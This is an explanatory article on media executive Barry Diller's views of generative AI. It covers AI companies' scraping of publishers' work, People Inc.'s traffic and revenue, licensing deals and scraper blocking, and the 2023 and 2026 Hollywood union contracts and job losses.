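# Barry Diller on generative AI, the media industry and the companies building AI

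## Who Barry Diller is and where his views on AI are recorded

Barry Diller, born in 1942, is an American media executive. He ran the film studios Paramount and Fox, founded the Fox television network with Rupert Murdoch, and from 1995 built a large group of internet companies. Today he chairs People Incorporated, which owns the biggest publisher in the United States, and the travel company Expedia Group. Since April 2023 he has talked in interviews and at conferences about generative AI, software that learns patterns from very large collections of existing work and uses them to produce text, images, sound or video. He thinks it could ruin publishers, but he has been much less worried about its effect on actors and writers. He also thinks nobody knows where the technology will lead.

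### From television to the internet

Diller started in the mailroom of the William Morris talent agency. In the podcast interview *From Hollywood to High Tech*, he told Guy Kawasaki that he ignored the job and spent three years reading the files in the agency's file room, a paper history of the entertainment business. He joined the ABC network in 1964 and created its Movie of the Week, a regular slot for 90-minute films made for television. From 1974 to 1984 he was chairman and chief executive of Paramount, which released *Saturday Night Fever*, *Grease* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in those years. He then ran 20th Century Fox until 1992, launched the Fox network and approved *The Simpsons*. He therefore has long experience of hiring the people whose work AI might replace, although he left Fox three decades before ChatGPT appeared.

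Diller began the second half of his career in 1995 by buying into Silver King Communications, which owned minor television stations and had about $40 million in sales, as he recalled in *Letter from Barry Diller to IAC Shareholders* (Diller, 2026). The company, which became IAC, merged with a home shopping channel, bought the USA Network and Universal's television business, then sold most of its television business and moved into online commerce. By Diller's count, it has owned and operated more than 200 businesses and turned 11 of them, including Expedia, into separate public companies. He stepped down as chief executive in 2010 and stayed on as chairman.

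Two episodes from those years bear on his current argument about copyright. When his company took over Ticketmaster in the late 1990s, it was suing Microsoft for displaying its ticket-selling web pages without permission. Diller did not want a fight with Microsoft and doubted that a small company could stop others from taking web material for free, so Ticketmaster did not pursue the case further. He told Kawasaki that the case was exactly analogous to scraping, the automated copying of web pages that AI companies now do. He also said that a Ticketmaster victory would have stymied the development of the web, which fits awkwardly with his criticism of scraping. In 2012 he was on the opposite side of a copyright dispute, as an investor in Aereo, a service that streamed broadcast television over the internet without paying the broadcasters. Aereo shut down in 2014 after the US Supreme Court ruled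 that its method broke copyright law.

### IAC becomes People Incorporated

IAC entered publishing in earnest in 2012, when it bought the reference site About.com for $300 million. It later split the site into specialist titles under the name Dotdash. In late 2021 it paid $2.7 billion for the magazines of Meredith, which had earlier bought Time Inc., and the combined publisher took the name Dotdash Meredith. In July 2025 the publisher renamed itself People Inc. after its best-known magazine.

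Diller announced in his shareholder letter of 28 April 2026 that the parent company, IAC, would also change its name. People Incorporated (2026) confirmed that the new legal name and the stock symbol PPLI took effect on 4 June 2026. People Inc. is the publisher, and People Incorporated is the listed company that owns it. Statements from before June 2026 refer to the parent as IAC.

People Inc. has more than 40 titles, including *People*, *Food & Wine*, *Travel + Leisure*, *InStyle*, *Better Homes & Gardens* and *Southern Living*. It puts their combined audience at 175 million people a month. They mostly publish celebrity news and service journalism, such as recipes, travel advice and home improvement. The parent also owns the news site The Daily Beast, which lost $11 million in 2023 but has since become profitable. In July, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the company was exploring a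 sale.

Neil Vogel, not Diller, runs the publisher from day to day. In the shareholder letter, Diller described his role as adviser, instigator and "sometimes irritant", while keeping charge of the company's investment in the casino operator MGM Resorts.

### How a chatbot uses a publisher's work

The software behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model, or LLM. It consists of billions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training. Developers first gather an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped, from sources such as web pages, books, newspaper archives and recipes. A program splits the text into words and fragments of words and feeds it to the model one stretch at a time. The model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. For example, the text might contain "preheat the oven to 350" followed by "degrees". If the model gave "degrees" a low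 probability, the program adjusts the numbers slightly to raise that probability. After this has been repeated over trillions of fragments, the model can write fluently about whatever its training text covered. Developers then train it further on sample conversations so that it answers questions.

A trained model stores what it learned from articles in its numerical parameters. It does not keep the articles themselves to consult, though it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in its training data. Blocking scraping now therefore does not affect models that have already learned from a publisher's pages.

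Many chatbots and search engines also use published work more directly. When someone asks a question, the software fetches current web pages and the model summarizes them. The summary may link to the pages, but a reader who already has the answer has little reason to visit them.

A publisher funded by advertising earns money when people visit its pages. In ordinary web search, a person looking for a banana bread recipe clicked a link in the results and landed on a page with advertisements around the recipe. The trade calls such visits referral traffic, and most of it came from Google. Suppose a recipe page gets a million visits a month from search and earns $20 for every thousand, or $20,000 a month. If 40 percent of those people now read the recipe in a chatbot instead, the publisher loses $8,000 a month, while testing and photographing the recipe costs as much as before.

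The Decoder's *Publishers join forces to demand billions in royalties from chatbot providers* (2023) already described publishers' loss of visitors as a critical issue, alongside the earlier use of their articles for training. Others besides Diller still share this worry. *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers* (Katz, October 2026) reported the same warning from Jim Lanzone, the head of Yahoo.

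Publishers can take AI companies to court or sign licensing deals that pay them for the use of their material. In the United States, the legal dispute is over whether AI training is covered by fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. AI companies say it is, and Diller disagrees.

### What he has said, and in what form it survives

Diller's public statements since 2023 survive in several forms, and they are not equally good evidence of what he thinks. Full transcripts are the best, because they give his wording and the question he was answering. There are two:

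- 16 July 2023, *Face the Nation* on CBS, with Margaret Brennan, days after Hollywood's actors joined its writers on strike: AI and the strike, copyright, and a lawsuit that publishers were planning.
- Undated, but later than his memoir of May 2025 and apparently earlier than the renaming of IAC, the podcast *Remarkable People*, with Guy Kawasaki: scraping, fair use, the pay of AI researchers, and the character of people in technology.

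The remarks he made on stage survive mostly in the selections of reporters and organisers:

- 10 April 2023, Semafor Media Summit, New York: why publishers should take AI companies to court.
- 10 May 2023, Sir Harry Evans summit on investigative journalism, London, with Tina Brown: the danger to news publishers, and an alliance against it.
- 26 February 2026, Upfront Summit, Los Angeles, with Jason Rapp: his first sight of ChatGPT, the prices investors pay for AI companies, and Expedia's use of AI.
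- 5 May 2026, the Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything Festival: his wish to buy CNN, with which TheWrap, in *Barry Diller Declares He'd 'Absolutely' Buy CNN If Given the Chance*, led its report.

One company document carries his signature:

- 28 April 2026, letter to IAC's shareholders: the new name, the publisher's preparation for a time without search traffic, and its AI tool for targeting advertisements.

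Press reports can differ from what Diller said, as the CBS interview shows. Fortune (2023) wrote that he was more concerned about AI's impact on publishing than on Hollywood, and accurately quoted him as saying that without protection for copyright "all is lost". But in CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation," July 16, 2023* (2023) he never ranks the two industries. Fortune's comparison is a fair inference from two separate answers. In one he plays down the danger to actors and writers, and in the other, after Brennan asks whether he means to sue, he predicts a long-term catastrophe for publishers. The transcript also includes a slip that an editor would probably remove. Diller complains that Google and Microsoft rely on fair use, then says that the way forward is to "protect fair use", and immediately corrects himself to copyright.

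More than one outlet covered Diller's remarks at each of the 2023 summits, which makes the record somewhat more reliable. Prakash (2023), in *Billionaire mogul Barry Diller has some advice for the media about A.I*, reported his call to sue, and Semafor, which hosted the event, listed his case for standing up to AI among its highlights. TIME and Ponsford (2023), in *Barry Diller joins News Corp and Axel Springer to fight 'destructive' AI*, both quote him telling publishers in London that they would be making a "terrible mistake" if they let ChatGPT take their work. He very likely used that phrase, since both reporters were in the room.

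The Upfront session is less fully documented. The Upfront Summit agenda names the interviewer, and the Upfront Summit (2026) speakers page gives the date. The source for what Diller said is Upfront Ventures' *2026 Upfront Summit Live Blog* (2026), a set of bullet points by the investment firm that ran the conference. The blog leaves out Rapp's questions and puts only some of the points in quotation marks. Its line that AI is unlikely to replace full-length storytelling in a meaningful way, for instance, could be Diller's wording or the note-taker's.

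The weakest source is a teaser that the website Mad Cornish Projectionist reposted without a date. In it, Diller says of how AI will disrupt Hollywood, "I don't think you're going to need anyone." Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what he told CBS. But the teaser leaves out the question and the surrounding sentences, so we can't tell what he thought nobody would be needed for, or whether he was joking.

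Company documents are good evidence of what the business did but poor evidence of what its chairman privately believes, because executives write them for investors and lawyers check them. The April 2026 shareholder letter is a partial exception, since Diller signed it and parts of it sound like him. In it he says the publisher is thriving. The same press release includes a list of the company's risks below his signature, and the first is the effect of AI, including AI features in search engines, on traffic and revenue. Securities law encourages such lists, so this one doesn't show that the company is alarmed, but the cheerful letter alone gives an incomplete picture of how the company sees AI.

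### His interests and his expertise

Diller has money at stake in most of what he says about AI. The publisher he chairs wants AI companies to pay for its material. In July 2023, Smith reported in *Publishers want billions, not millions, from AI* that IAC was close to forming a coalition with The New York Times, News Corp and Axel Springer that could lead a lawsuit and press for legislation. People Inc. has since signed licensing deals with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, so it now also earns money from the companies he criticises. The publisher's profit matters to its parent company. Axios, in *IAC rebrands to People Incorporated amid broader strategic shift* (2026), put it at about $357 million in 2025, up from about $152 million in 2022. The risk list attached to Diller's letter also mentions that he and related parties hold concentrated voting control.

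Expedia gives Diller a second interest in AI, which could either hurt or help the company. Many travellers find hotels and flights through online search, so a chatbot that plans and books trips by itself could cut Expedia out, much as it can cut out a magazine. But Expedia can also build such tools, and according to Upfront Ventures, Diller believes Expedia could become one of the most powerful applications of AI, with an advantage that is defensible "for a period of time". He therefore gains as a travel executive if AI works well and Expedia gets to use it, though as a publisher he also gains if AI companies must pay for what they take.

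Diller told shareholders that IAC had looked for businesses that technology could not cut out as middlemen, and settled on MGM Resorts, of which it now owns 26 percent. He reasoned that no software will replace a trip to Las Vegas, and called the pairing of a mostly virtual media business with hotels and casinos "a perfect hedge". The investment is some evidence that he means his warnings, since someone who was only bargaining for licence fees would have less reason to put so much of the company's money into a business AI cannot replace. The evidence is not strong, because IAC bought its first 12 percent in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

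These interests don't make him wrong, and a publisher is well placed to notice that readers have stopped arriving. He has less authority on the technology itself, as he admits. When Kawasaki asked about Mark Zuckerberg offering $100 million to individual AI specialists, Diller described his expertise in AI as "probably minimal", took back the "probably", and added that he had no credibility on the subject but was still skeptical.

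## Publishing: his warnings and his company's record

Diller's warning to publishers has changed little since he gave it at the Semafor summit in April 2023. He argues that if AI companies can take published work and use it to answer readers' questions, publishers will lose the visits that fund the work, and eventually nobody will be able to afford to produce anything new.

### How AI could ruin a publisher

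At the time of the Semafor summit, ChatGPT was no substitute for the day's news because OpenAI had trained it on text that ran only to 2021. Prakash reported Diller's view that the real threat would come once the company caught up with current material. Business Insider's *Billionaire Barry Diller says the media should 'absolutely' sue AI makers* (2023) quotes a recording in which he objected to AI companies taking articles to use "in real time to actually cannibalize everything". He was right to single out this use, because it replaces visits to publishers' sites more directly than training on old articles does.

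In London a month later he spoke more about training. TIME explained that a chatbot trained on news archives endangers subscription publishers because it lets people learn what the archives contain without paying. On CBS in July he qualified his prediction, saying the result would be catastrophic without a business model that supports professional work. In 2025 he told Kawasaki that if LLMs take in everything that copyright can cover, "there will be no publishing".

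In 2023 Joey Levin, then IAC's chief executive, told Smith he feared that Google would answer people's questions with a chatbot instead of sending them to web pages. A *Food & Wine* review, for example, would be reduced to the name of a Malbec, with no credit to the magazine. "The machine doesn't drink any wine," he said. He thought search engines had been designed to find the best of the internet, and LLMs to steal it. Google has since built much of what he described. Its AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, now appear above the links on most of the searches that matter to People Inc.

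The last step in the argument is the weakest. AI companies need new articles too, so they have a reason to pay for them before the supply runs out. But each would rather a competitor paid, and a publisher could go bankrupt while they waited. The argument also depends on publishers earning their money from visits, which was much truer of Diller's company in 2023 than it is now.

### Free news, recorded music and Ticketmaster

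Diller's favourite comparison is with the early web. Publishers put their work online for free, he told CBS, and it "almost killed" them before paywalls returned 15 years later. Ponsford quotes him as saying in London that this took The New York Times "to the hour of bankruptcy". Fifteen years is about right for the Times, which opened its website in 1996 and put up its lasting paywall in 2011. Diller exaggerates how close it came to bankruptcy, though it did have to borrow $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim in 2009.

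The comparison works as a warning about delay, since it is hard to charge readers who are used to free news. But publishers chose to give their work away in the 1990s, and each could start charging without the others. AI companies took the work without asking, and a new paywall does nothing about what a model has already learned. Free articles were also only part of the newspapers' trouble, because they lost classified advertising to sites such as Craigslist at the same time. It is also hard to charge for recipes when so many are free, and the websites of Diller's own company relied mainly on advertising rather than paywalls. Tobitt (2026) reported in *People Inc not blocking Google ‘at the moment’* that the company began rolling out a series of digital subscriptions only in the summer of 2026.

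He compared publishing with recorded music in the Kawasaki podcast. The music business went through "fifteen years of destruction", he said, until Spotify and Apple Music came along and properly guarded copyright. His timing is about right. Napster, which made it easy to copy songs for free, appeared in 1999, and the industry's worldwide revenue fell by roughly 40 percent before it began to recover in 2015. Diller's explanation of the recovery is less convincing. The record companies had beaten Napster in court by 2001, but sales kept falling for more than a decade. Revenue recovered because people found a legal service more convenient than piracy.

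The record companies also had an advantage that publishers lack. Three of them control most of the world's popular recordings, so Spotify could hardly operate without their agreement. A listener who wants a certain song won't accept a different one, but someone asking a chatbot how long to roast a chicken doesn't care which magazine the answer came from.

His third comparison, Ticketmaster's 1997 suit against Microsoft, fits worst, although he called it exact. The case is better known as a dispute over deep linking, because Microsoft's Seattle city guide sent people straight to Ticketmaster's event pages, bypassing its home page and the advertisements there. Ticketmaster still got the customer and sold the ticket, whereas a publisher often gets no visitor when a chatbot uses its article in an answer. Kawasaki pointed out that Ticketmaster sold tickets, not content, and Diller replied that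 the pages were still copyrighted. The case is more useful as an example of how little one small company can do alone, and since 2023 Diller has wanted publishers to act together.

### Bargaining power

Diller wants to make it impossible for AI companies to take publishers' work without paying. Lawsuits, new laws and technical barriers are all ways to do this. He told Kawasaki that publishers would have no leverage until AI companies "cannot appropriate your property" and have to ask for terms.

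That helps to explain why his legal position is inconsistent. In April 2023 he said publishers could "absolutely sue under copyright law", but in London he said that fair use had to be redefined and that his group would change the law if necessary, which it would not be if existing law already forbade the copying. On CBS he said he did not expect the litigation to end in a courtroom and hoped it would lead to legislation. Copyright also helps his company less than it helps a novelist, because it protects the way a writer expresses things but not facts or a bare list of ingredients. Smith reported in 2023 that publishers were watching a Delaware case over an AI company's copying of legal texts from Westlaw. The judge rejected the fair use defence in February 2025, and the AI company appealed, but its product was a legal search tool and did not write text as a chatbot does.

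Diller spent much of 2023 trying to unite the publishers. Tani, who writes Semafor's media newsletter, reported after the April summit that Diller was close to getting them to band together against scraping. In London, Diller named News Corp and Axel Springer as partners, and by July the group included The New York Times. Smith wrote that the technology companies hoped to settle with the publishers for tens of millions of dollars, on the model of Facebook's payments to newspapers, which reportedly came to more than $20 million a year for the Times. The publishers thought the industry should get billions.

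Technology executives replied that they had no business model for AI yet and no profits to share, because the models cost so much to run. Diller had already described this problem on CBS. Google was willing to offer publishers a share of revenue, he said, but there was none: "So what percent of zero would you like today?" He called the offer rational, "but it's not the point". His argument was the stronger one, because a company that is losing money still pays its engineers and its electricity bill. OpenAI was paying several publishers within a year, long before it had profits to share.

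The coalition never brought a joint lawsuit. Axel Springer signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in December 2023, and later that month The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on its own. News Corp and Diller's publishing company both signed with OpenAI in May 2024.

His company's deal with OpenAI fits poorly with what he had said ten months earlier. When Margaret Brennan asked about the Associated Press, which had just agreed to license part of its archive to OpenAI, he called the agreement "probably meaningless" and said it would not solve anything. The AP sells news to other outlets, so OpenAI was one more customer, but a publisher that relies on advertising needs a fee large enough to make up for its lost visitors. That is a reason to doubt that the OpenAI deal solved much for his company either.

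### Blocking the scrapers

By 2025 Diller was recommending a more practical defense against scrapers. Websites have long been able to post a file asking scrapers to stay away, but scrapers can ignore it. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, can recognize many scrapers and refuse to send them the page, or demand payment before sending it. Diller told Kawasaki that every publisher should use Cloudflare's service: "I shout it to the skies." He added that he hoped his own company was doing so.

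Neil Vogel, who runs People Inc., said on the autumn 2025 earnings call that the publisher had started blocking AI scrapers that summer, and that this "brought almost everyone to the table" (IAC, 2025). He also announced the first deal since then, with Microsoft, which was setting up a marketplace where AI companies would pay each time they used a publisher's material. Microsoft's Copilot assistant would be the first buyer. OpenAI pays People Inc. for as much material as it wants to use, which Vogel called the "all-you-can-eat" model. People Inc. reached a similar all-you-can-eat agreement with Meta at the end of 2025.

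The order of events only partly supports Diller's theory. OpenAI signed a year before the blocking began, so it must have had other reasons to pay, perhaps including the wish to avoid a lawsuit. Microsoft and Meta signed afterwards, as Diller would have predicted, but Vogel says that AI companies increasingly want new information, and they might have paid for it even without the blocking.

Google is the better test of Diller's argument about leverage, because it uses the same scraper for its search engine and its AI answers, so a publisher that blocks the scraper disappears from both. *Google's AI is the 'worst' for stealing content, says People CEO* (Roberts, 2025) reports that Vogel called Google the worst offender at Fortune's technology conference in September 2025. In May 2026 he said that blocking had led to productive talks with all kinds of companies, "with the notable exception of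 Google" (Tobitt, 2026, *Beyond websites*). Google is the only large company that People Inc. can't block without serious harm and, as Diller's argument implies, the only one that won't negotiate.

Vogel said in July 2026 that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table". In August he told investors that he would not do it yet, because search still brought in too many readers. Britain's competition authority has told Google to separate its search and AI scrapers, and Google is testing a way to do it, but American publishers cannot block one without the other. Diller has called for every publisher to block Google at the same time, but as with other boycotts, a publisher could gain by staying out, since if all the recipe sites but one blocked Google, the remaining site would get the traffic.

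His company has sued Google, but not over AI. Dotdash Meredith's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief*, filed in New York on 29 August 2025, is an antitrust case about the software that sells advertising space on websites, so a win would bring the company money but no precedent on AI. According to PPC Land's *Dotdash Meredith sues Google for antitrust violations seeking damages*, the central allegation is that Google controls over 90 percent of the market for the tools publishers use to manage their ads. The US government had already proved in its own case that Google held illegal monopolies in this business, and a judge ruled in similar suits by Gannett and the Daily Mail that publishers need not prove it again. Diller told investors that he doesn't like lawsuits but had "no choice", with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The company expects to spend $15 million on the case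 in 2026 and to finish it in the first half of 2027.

### What happened to the traffic and the money

Diller was right that readers would stop arriving. Google search supplied 54 percent of visits to the publisher's main sites in the autumn of 2023 and 21 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* put the share at 60 percent in 2021, and Tobitt put its peak at roughly two-thirds. The Japanese trade report *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026) put the fall in Google traffic at 70 percent over the two years to the third quarter of 2026.

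The company blames AI for most of this. It has an interest in saying so because it is suing Google, but the timing fits, and it isn't alone. Ziff Davis, a rival publisher, lost 37 percent of its Google traffic (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). Google says in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, and that sites with in-depth reviews or original analysis are generally gaining. That could be true of the web as a whole even if big publishers of recipes and household advice are losing heavily.

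Revenue has held up much better than traffic. The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, using figures from IAC, Tobitt, 久遠, AdExchanger's *People Inc looks inward for growth as its search traffic downsizes* and Rijo's *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (2026).

| Quarter | Visits to main sites | Digital revenue | Share of digital revenue not tied to visits |
|---|---|---|---|
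| Q3 2025 | −6% | +9% | over a third |
| Q1 2026 | −17% | +8% | 41% |
| Q2 2026 | −22% | +6% | 43% |
| Q3 2026 | −26% | +2% | 43% |

The company's growth rates are more reliable than its dollar amounts because it has revised its older figures. It first reported digital revenue of $269 million for the third quarter of 2025 and now reports $283.2 million. Digital revenue in the latest quarter was $288.5 million.

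Two things sustained the company's revenue. First, advertisers paid more for the remaining readers. In the second quarter of 2026, visits fell by 22 percent but income from them fell by only 1 percent, so each visit earned about a quarter more than before. Second, the company found income that does not depend on visits, including events, sponsored video series, payments from Apple News and AI companies, and D/Cipher+, which uses data about the interests of the company's readers to target advertisements on other websites.

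So far the company has covered a heavy loss with other income, but by a smaller margin each quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, digital advertising fell by 8 percent. Licensing revenue rose by 49 percent to $52.7 million, an increase of about $17 million, while total digital revenue grew by about $5 million. Without the extra licensing money, digital revenue would have shrunk by roughly 4 percent. Licensing also includes money from Apple News and other partners, so the share of digital revenue that came from licensing to AI companies was less than 18 percent.

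The publisher's total revenue fell 5 percent to $409.9 million, with print revenue down 16 percent. Magazines were losing print readers long before ChatGPT, so the print decline is weak evidence of AI's effect. The parent company's net loss of $687.5 million is even weaker evidence, because it came almost entirely from a fall in the price of its MGM shares.

Diller has sounded very different with investors than he did in 2023. On the autumn 2025 call he called the idea that "content is dead" "a giant overreaction", though he added that publishers who kept to the old ways were in trouble. In May 2026 he said that publishers had been "serfs" on Google's land, and that his company now had its "own traffic with our own hands". His description of publishers' dependence on Google is fair, but his claim about his company's traffic doesn't fit its own numbers. VideoWeek (2026) reported that visits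 from Google search fell by 40 percent in the following quarter, while all visits fell by 22 percent. Since Google's remaining share was 21 percent, visits from everywhere else must have fallen by about 15 percent. Much of the new income also depends on Apple, Meta and other large technology companies, which can change their terms as Google did.

The publisher has also been cutting staff. *People Inc. Cuts 195 Staffers Across Print and Legacy Web Brands* (Knapp, 2026) reports that it laid off about 6 percent of its workforce in the autumn of 2025, to free money for new projects, and another 195 people in October 2026. Its output has grown, though Diller predicted that lost income would mean less new work. Vogel said in May 2026 that the company was producing 50 percent more material than three years earlier at the same cost, and he partly credited AI.

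## Film and television: his 2023 forecast and what followed

Diller expected AI to do much less harm in film and television than in publishing. He gave his reasons in the CBS interview of July 2023, when Hollywood's actors and writers were on strike together for the first time since 1960. *Barry Diller calls A.I. 'overhyped to death'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that about 65,000 actors and more than 11,000 writers were on strike. Both groups wanted more money from streaming and limits on AI, and the actors' chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called AI an "existential threat". In the interview, Margaret Brennan read Diller a warning from the actors' union president, Fran Drescher, that they would all be "in jeopardy of being replaced by machines".

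### What he predicted

Diller called the fear of replacement by AI "overhyped to death". He told CBS News that writers would be "assisted, not replaced", and he did not expect AI-generated actors. He gave no date for these predictions.

Brennan asked Diller what restrictions he would put on generative AI if he ran a studio, and Diller didn't name any. He said "not much is going to happen" for one to three years, and after that "there are, of course, all these issues". He began to say what the issues were not, broke off, and repeated that AI would not replace actors or writers, so he was not predicting that replacement would start in 2026.

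He was far more worried about the strike. The pandemic had "killed theaters", and the studios had lost heavily on streaming. If the strike lasted until Christmas, he said, there would be few new programs in 2024, subscribers would cancel, and the studios would have no money to start up again. He feared the "absolute collapse of an entire industry" and called for a settlement by 1 September. The writers settled in late September and the actors in November. Subscribers did not leave, and Netflix alone gained about 41 million in 2024.

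### The Shakespeare argument

Diller thought writers were safe. He argued that a model can take in everything and produce something that sounds like Shakespeare, but "it is not original Shakespeare". He presumably meant that a model trained on old scripts can only recombine them. But Shakespeare borrowed most of his plots, and a lot of television recombines old material on purpose. A studio making the ninth season of a police drama may need only an adequate script at a lower price. Oddly for someone who once ordered television films by the dozen, Diller didn't say why AI could not supply one.

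He also treated assistance and replacement as alternatives, but AI that assists some writers can replace others. If it lets five writers on a series do the work of eight in the same time, the other three can lose their jobs.

The argument is weaker still for background actors, who aren't hired for their originality. The union and the studios were arguing about these actors that week. According to Mollman, Crabtree-Ireland said the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and then use their likenesses forever, without consent. The studios' spokesman denied this and said a studio could use a scan only in the film it had hired the actor for.

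Copyright gives studios a better reason to keep writers. American law protects only work with a human author, so anyone could copy a script that AI had written alone. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) gives this and fear of a public backlash as reasons why media companies say so little about their use of AI.

### What the unions won

The writers' 2023 contract comes close to making "assisted, not replaced" a rule. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026), AI does not count as a writer. A studio can't give someone a generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite, because that person counts as the first writer. The studio must also disclose any AI material it gives a writer. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but it can't require them to. These terms remove one way of saving money with AI, though they don't stop a studio from ordering fewer scripts.

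The actors' contract of the same year deals mostly with digital replicas, computer-made copies of a real actor's face, body or voice. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a studio needs consent to make a replica. It also needs consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, to put the replica in scenes beyond what the actor agreed to play. It must generally pay the actor for the days the scenes would have taken in person. Neither of Diller's words fits this arrangement well, because the actor gets paid for work a computer did, while the make-up artist and the driver who would have worked that day get nothing.

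The contract also covered synthetic performers, which look human but do not resemble any identifiable actor. In 2023 the studios agreed to notify the union and bargain before using one in place of an actor. Before the 2026 talks, many expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, under which a production using a synthetic performer would pay the union what a human would have earned. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources said this was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still only hypothetical for the studios. Their account is some of the best evidence for Diller's forecast, since it dates from May 2026, two months before his three years ran out, though the sources had a bargaining reason to play down the studios' plans.

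The union got a different protection, described in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The studios say they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. If a studio breaks the rule, the union can seek more in damages than an actor would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month, and that the uncertainty would itself put producers off.

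Other changes in 2026 added protections that the 2023 contract lacked. From July 2027, studios will need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub a film into another language, which the 2023 terms didn't require. Studios also can't use replicas to get around a strike when the actor could have refused the work.

Both unions also won the right to be notified and to have a discussion if a studio licenses their members' work to train a commercial AI system, but the WGA's summary of the writers' deal includes no guarantee of a share of the money. Diller wants to protect publishers' copyright, but copyright helps screenwriters less because the studio usually owns the script.

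Both contracts run until 2030. More than 90 percent of the actors who voted approved theirs, but WGAU's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) put turnout at only about 19 percent. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios asked for four years instead of the usual three. The longer term keeps the same AI rules in place for an extra year.

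The union contracts make Diller's forecast harder to judge. Studios may have kept hiring actors and writers because AI couldn't do the work, as he thought, or because the contracts made replacement expensive and legally risky.

### Why the jobs disappeared

Hollywood has lost many jobs since the interview. Politano counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries in the four years to September 2026. InternetUA's *Зникло понад 200 тисяч робочих місць* (2026), a Ukrainian account of that analysis, puts the loss in film and sound recording, a category that includes cinema staff, at over 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the workforce. Manfredi's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (2026) reports the losses for June 2026 alone. Film production in Los Angeles County fell by 52 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to the county analysis covered in Hall's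 *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (2026).

Wilkins (2026) reports Politano's figures under the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, a much firmer claim than Politano makes. He writes that the exact number of jobs lost to AI is extremely difficult to prove.

The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline. Jobs were already falling in 2022, when AI could not yet make usable video and ChatGPT had only just appeared. The losses also haven't sped up as the tools have improved. About 50,000 of the 200,000 job losses in Politano's figure came in the latest year, which matches the four-year average. This isn't conclusive, because AI could have replaced the streaming cutbacks as a cause without changing the total.

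Some of the work moved abroad. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026) summarizes a report, commissioned by several unions, which found that the share of major studios' films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 66 to 54 percent, and the share of their television episodes from 96 to 70 percent. The U.S. share of the films' cast and crew fell more steeply, from 72 to 43 percent. AI can't be the reason for this shift, because films shot abroad still need actors and a crew.

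Mergers are another cause of job losses. In *Hollywood Is Blaming AI for Its Job Losses. Merger Paperwork Says Otherwise*, published on an investment site, Thoelcke (2026) argues that the debt from a large merger explains job cuts better than AI does. This is plausible because a company with heavy interest payments has to cut costs, and executives may find it easier to talk about new technology than about debt. Even the Writers Guild, which has reason to blame AI, attributes the loss of writing jobs to "industry contraction" in its summary of the 2026 deal.

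Diller had told Brennan much the same in 2023, saying the studios were "retrenching" because of streaming losses. His explanation fits the job figures better than the idea that AI replaced workers, although some artists and editors may well have lost work to AI without it showing clearly in national statistics.

### How studios have used AI

Netflix said in July 2025 that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and that the shot took a tenth of the usual time. The company said this had helped a production that could not otherwise have afforded the effect. That supports Diller's view of AI as an assistant, though he had spoken only of writers and performers, and studios could also need fewer effects artists if the work goes ten times faster.

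*David Ellison's AI Plan* (Barmack, 2026) reports that Ellison, who runs Paramount, told a finance conference in March 2026 that AI could let the studio make a film "15 times, 20 times", test the versions on audiences and learn from the response. A big studio film can cost $100 million, so the plan makes sense only if AI produces most of the extra footage. If that footage used digital replicas of actors, the actors' contract would often require consent and more pay.

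Ellison has not shown that this works. Barmack expects the changes to begin in the back office, where neither the writers' nor the actors' contract applies. He also points out that Ellison has reasons to be enthusiastic. Ellison's combined Paramount and Warner business has $80 billion of debt, and his father's company, Oracle, is spending heavily on data centers for AI.

The plan is also nearly the opposite of how Diller says he chose films when he ran Paramount. He told Kawasaki that to judge an idea "you don't listen to research, or data" but to your instincts, after a lot of argument. If Ellison is right, AI would replace some of the judgment of executives like Diller. Diller didn't mention that possibility on CBS.

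Diller was mostly right about actors and writers for the three years he named. Studios experimented more with AI, but there is little sign that they replaced either group with it on a large scale. His forecast of "not much" was too dismissive if it included visual effects. His forecast of "all these issues" for the later period, which began only in July 2026, is too vague to test.

### His answer in 2025

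Kawasaki asked Diller in 2025 whether entertainment would all turn into TikTok videos and whether creative genius was gone. Diller said no. He said people already had so much to choose from that even a successful series or film was soon "come and gone". He expected still more choice and more creators. Some of them might be AI, but humans would go on making things. He said "I do not know if there's a contest between the two" and was sure only that a robot would beat a human physically.

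In 2023 Diller had described AI as a writer's assistant, but now he allowed that it might be a creator itself. This was a concession, because the Shakespeare argument had denied that a model's work could be original. His remark about too much choice also suggests why AI could compete with human creators. Viewers have limited time, so many machine-made shows could draw them away from human work even if no studio fired a writer.

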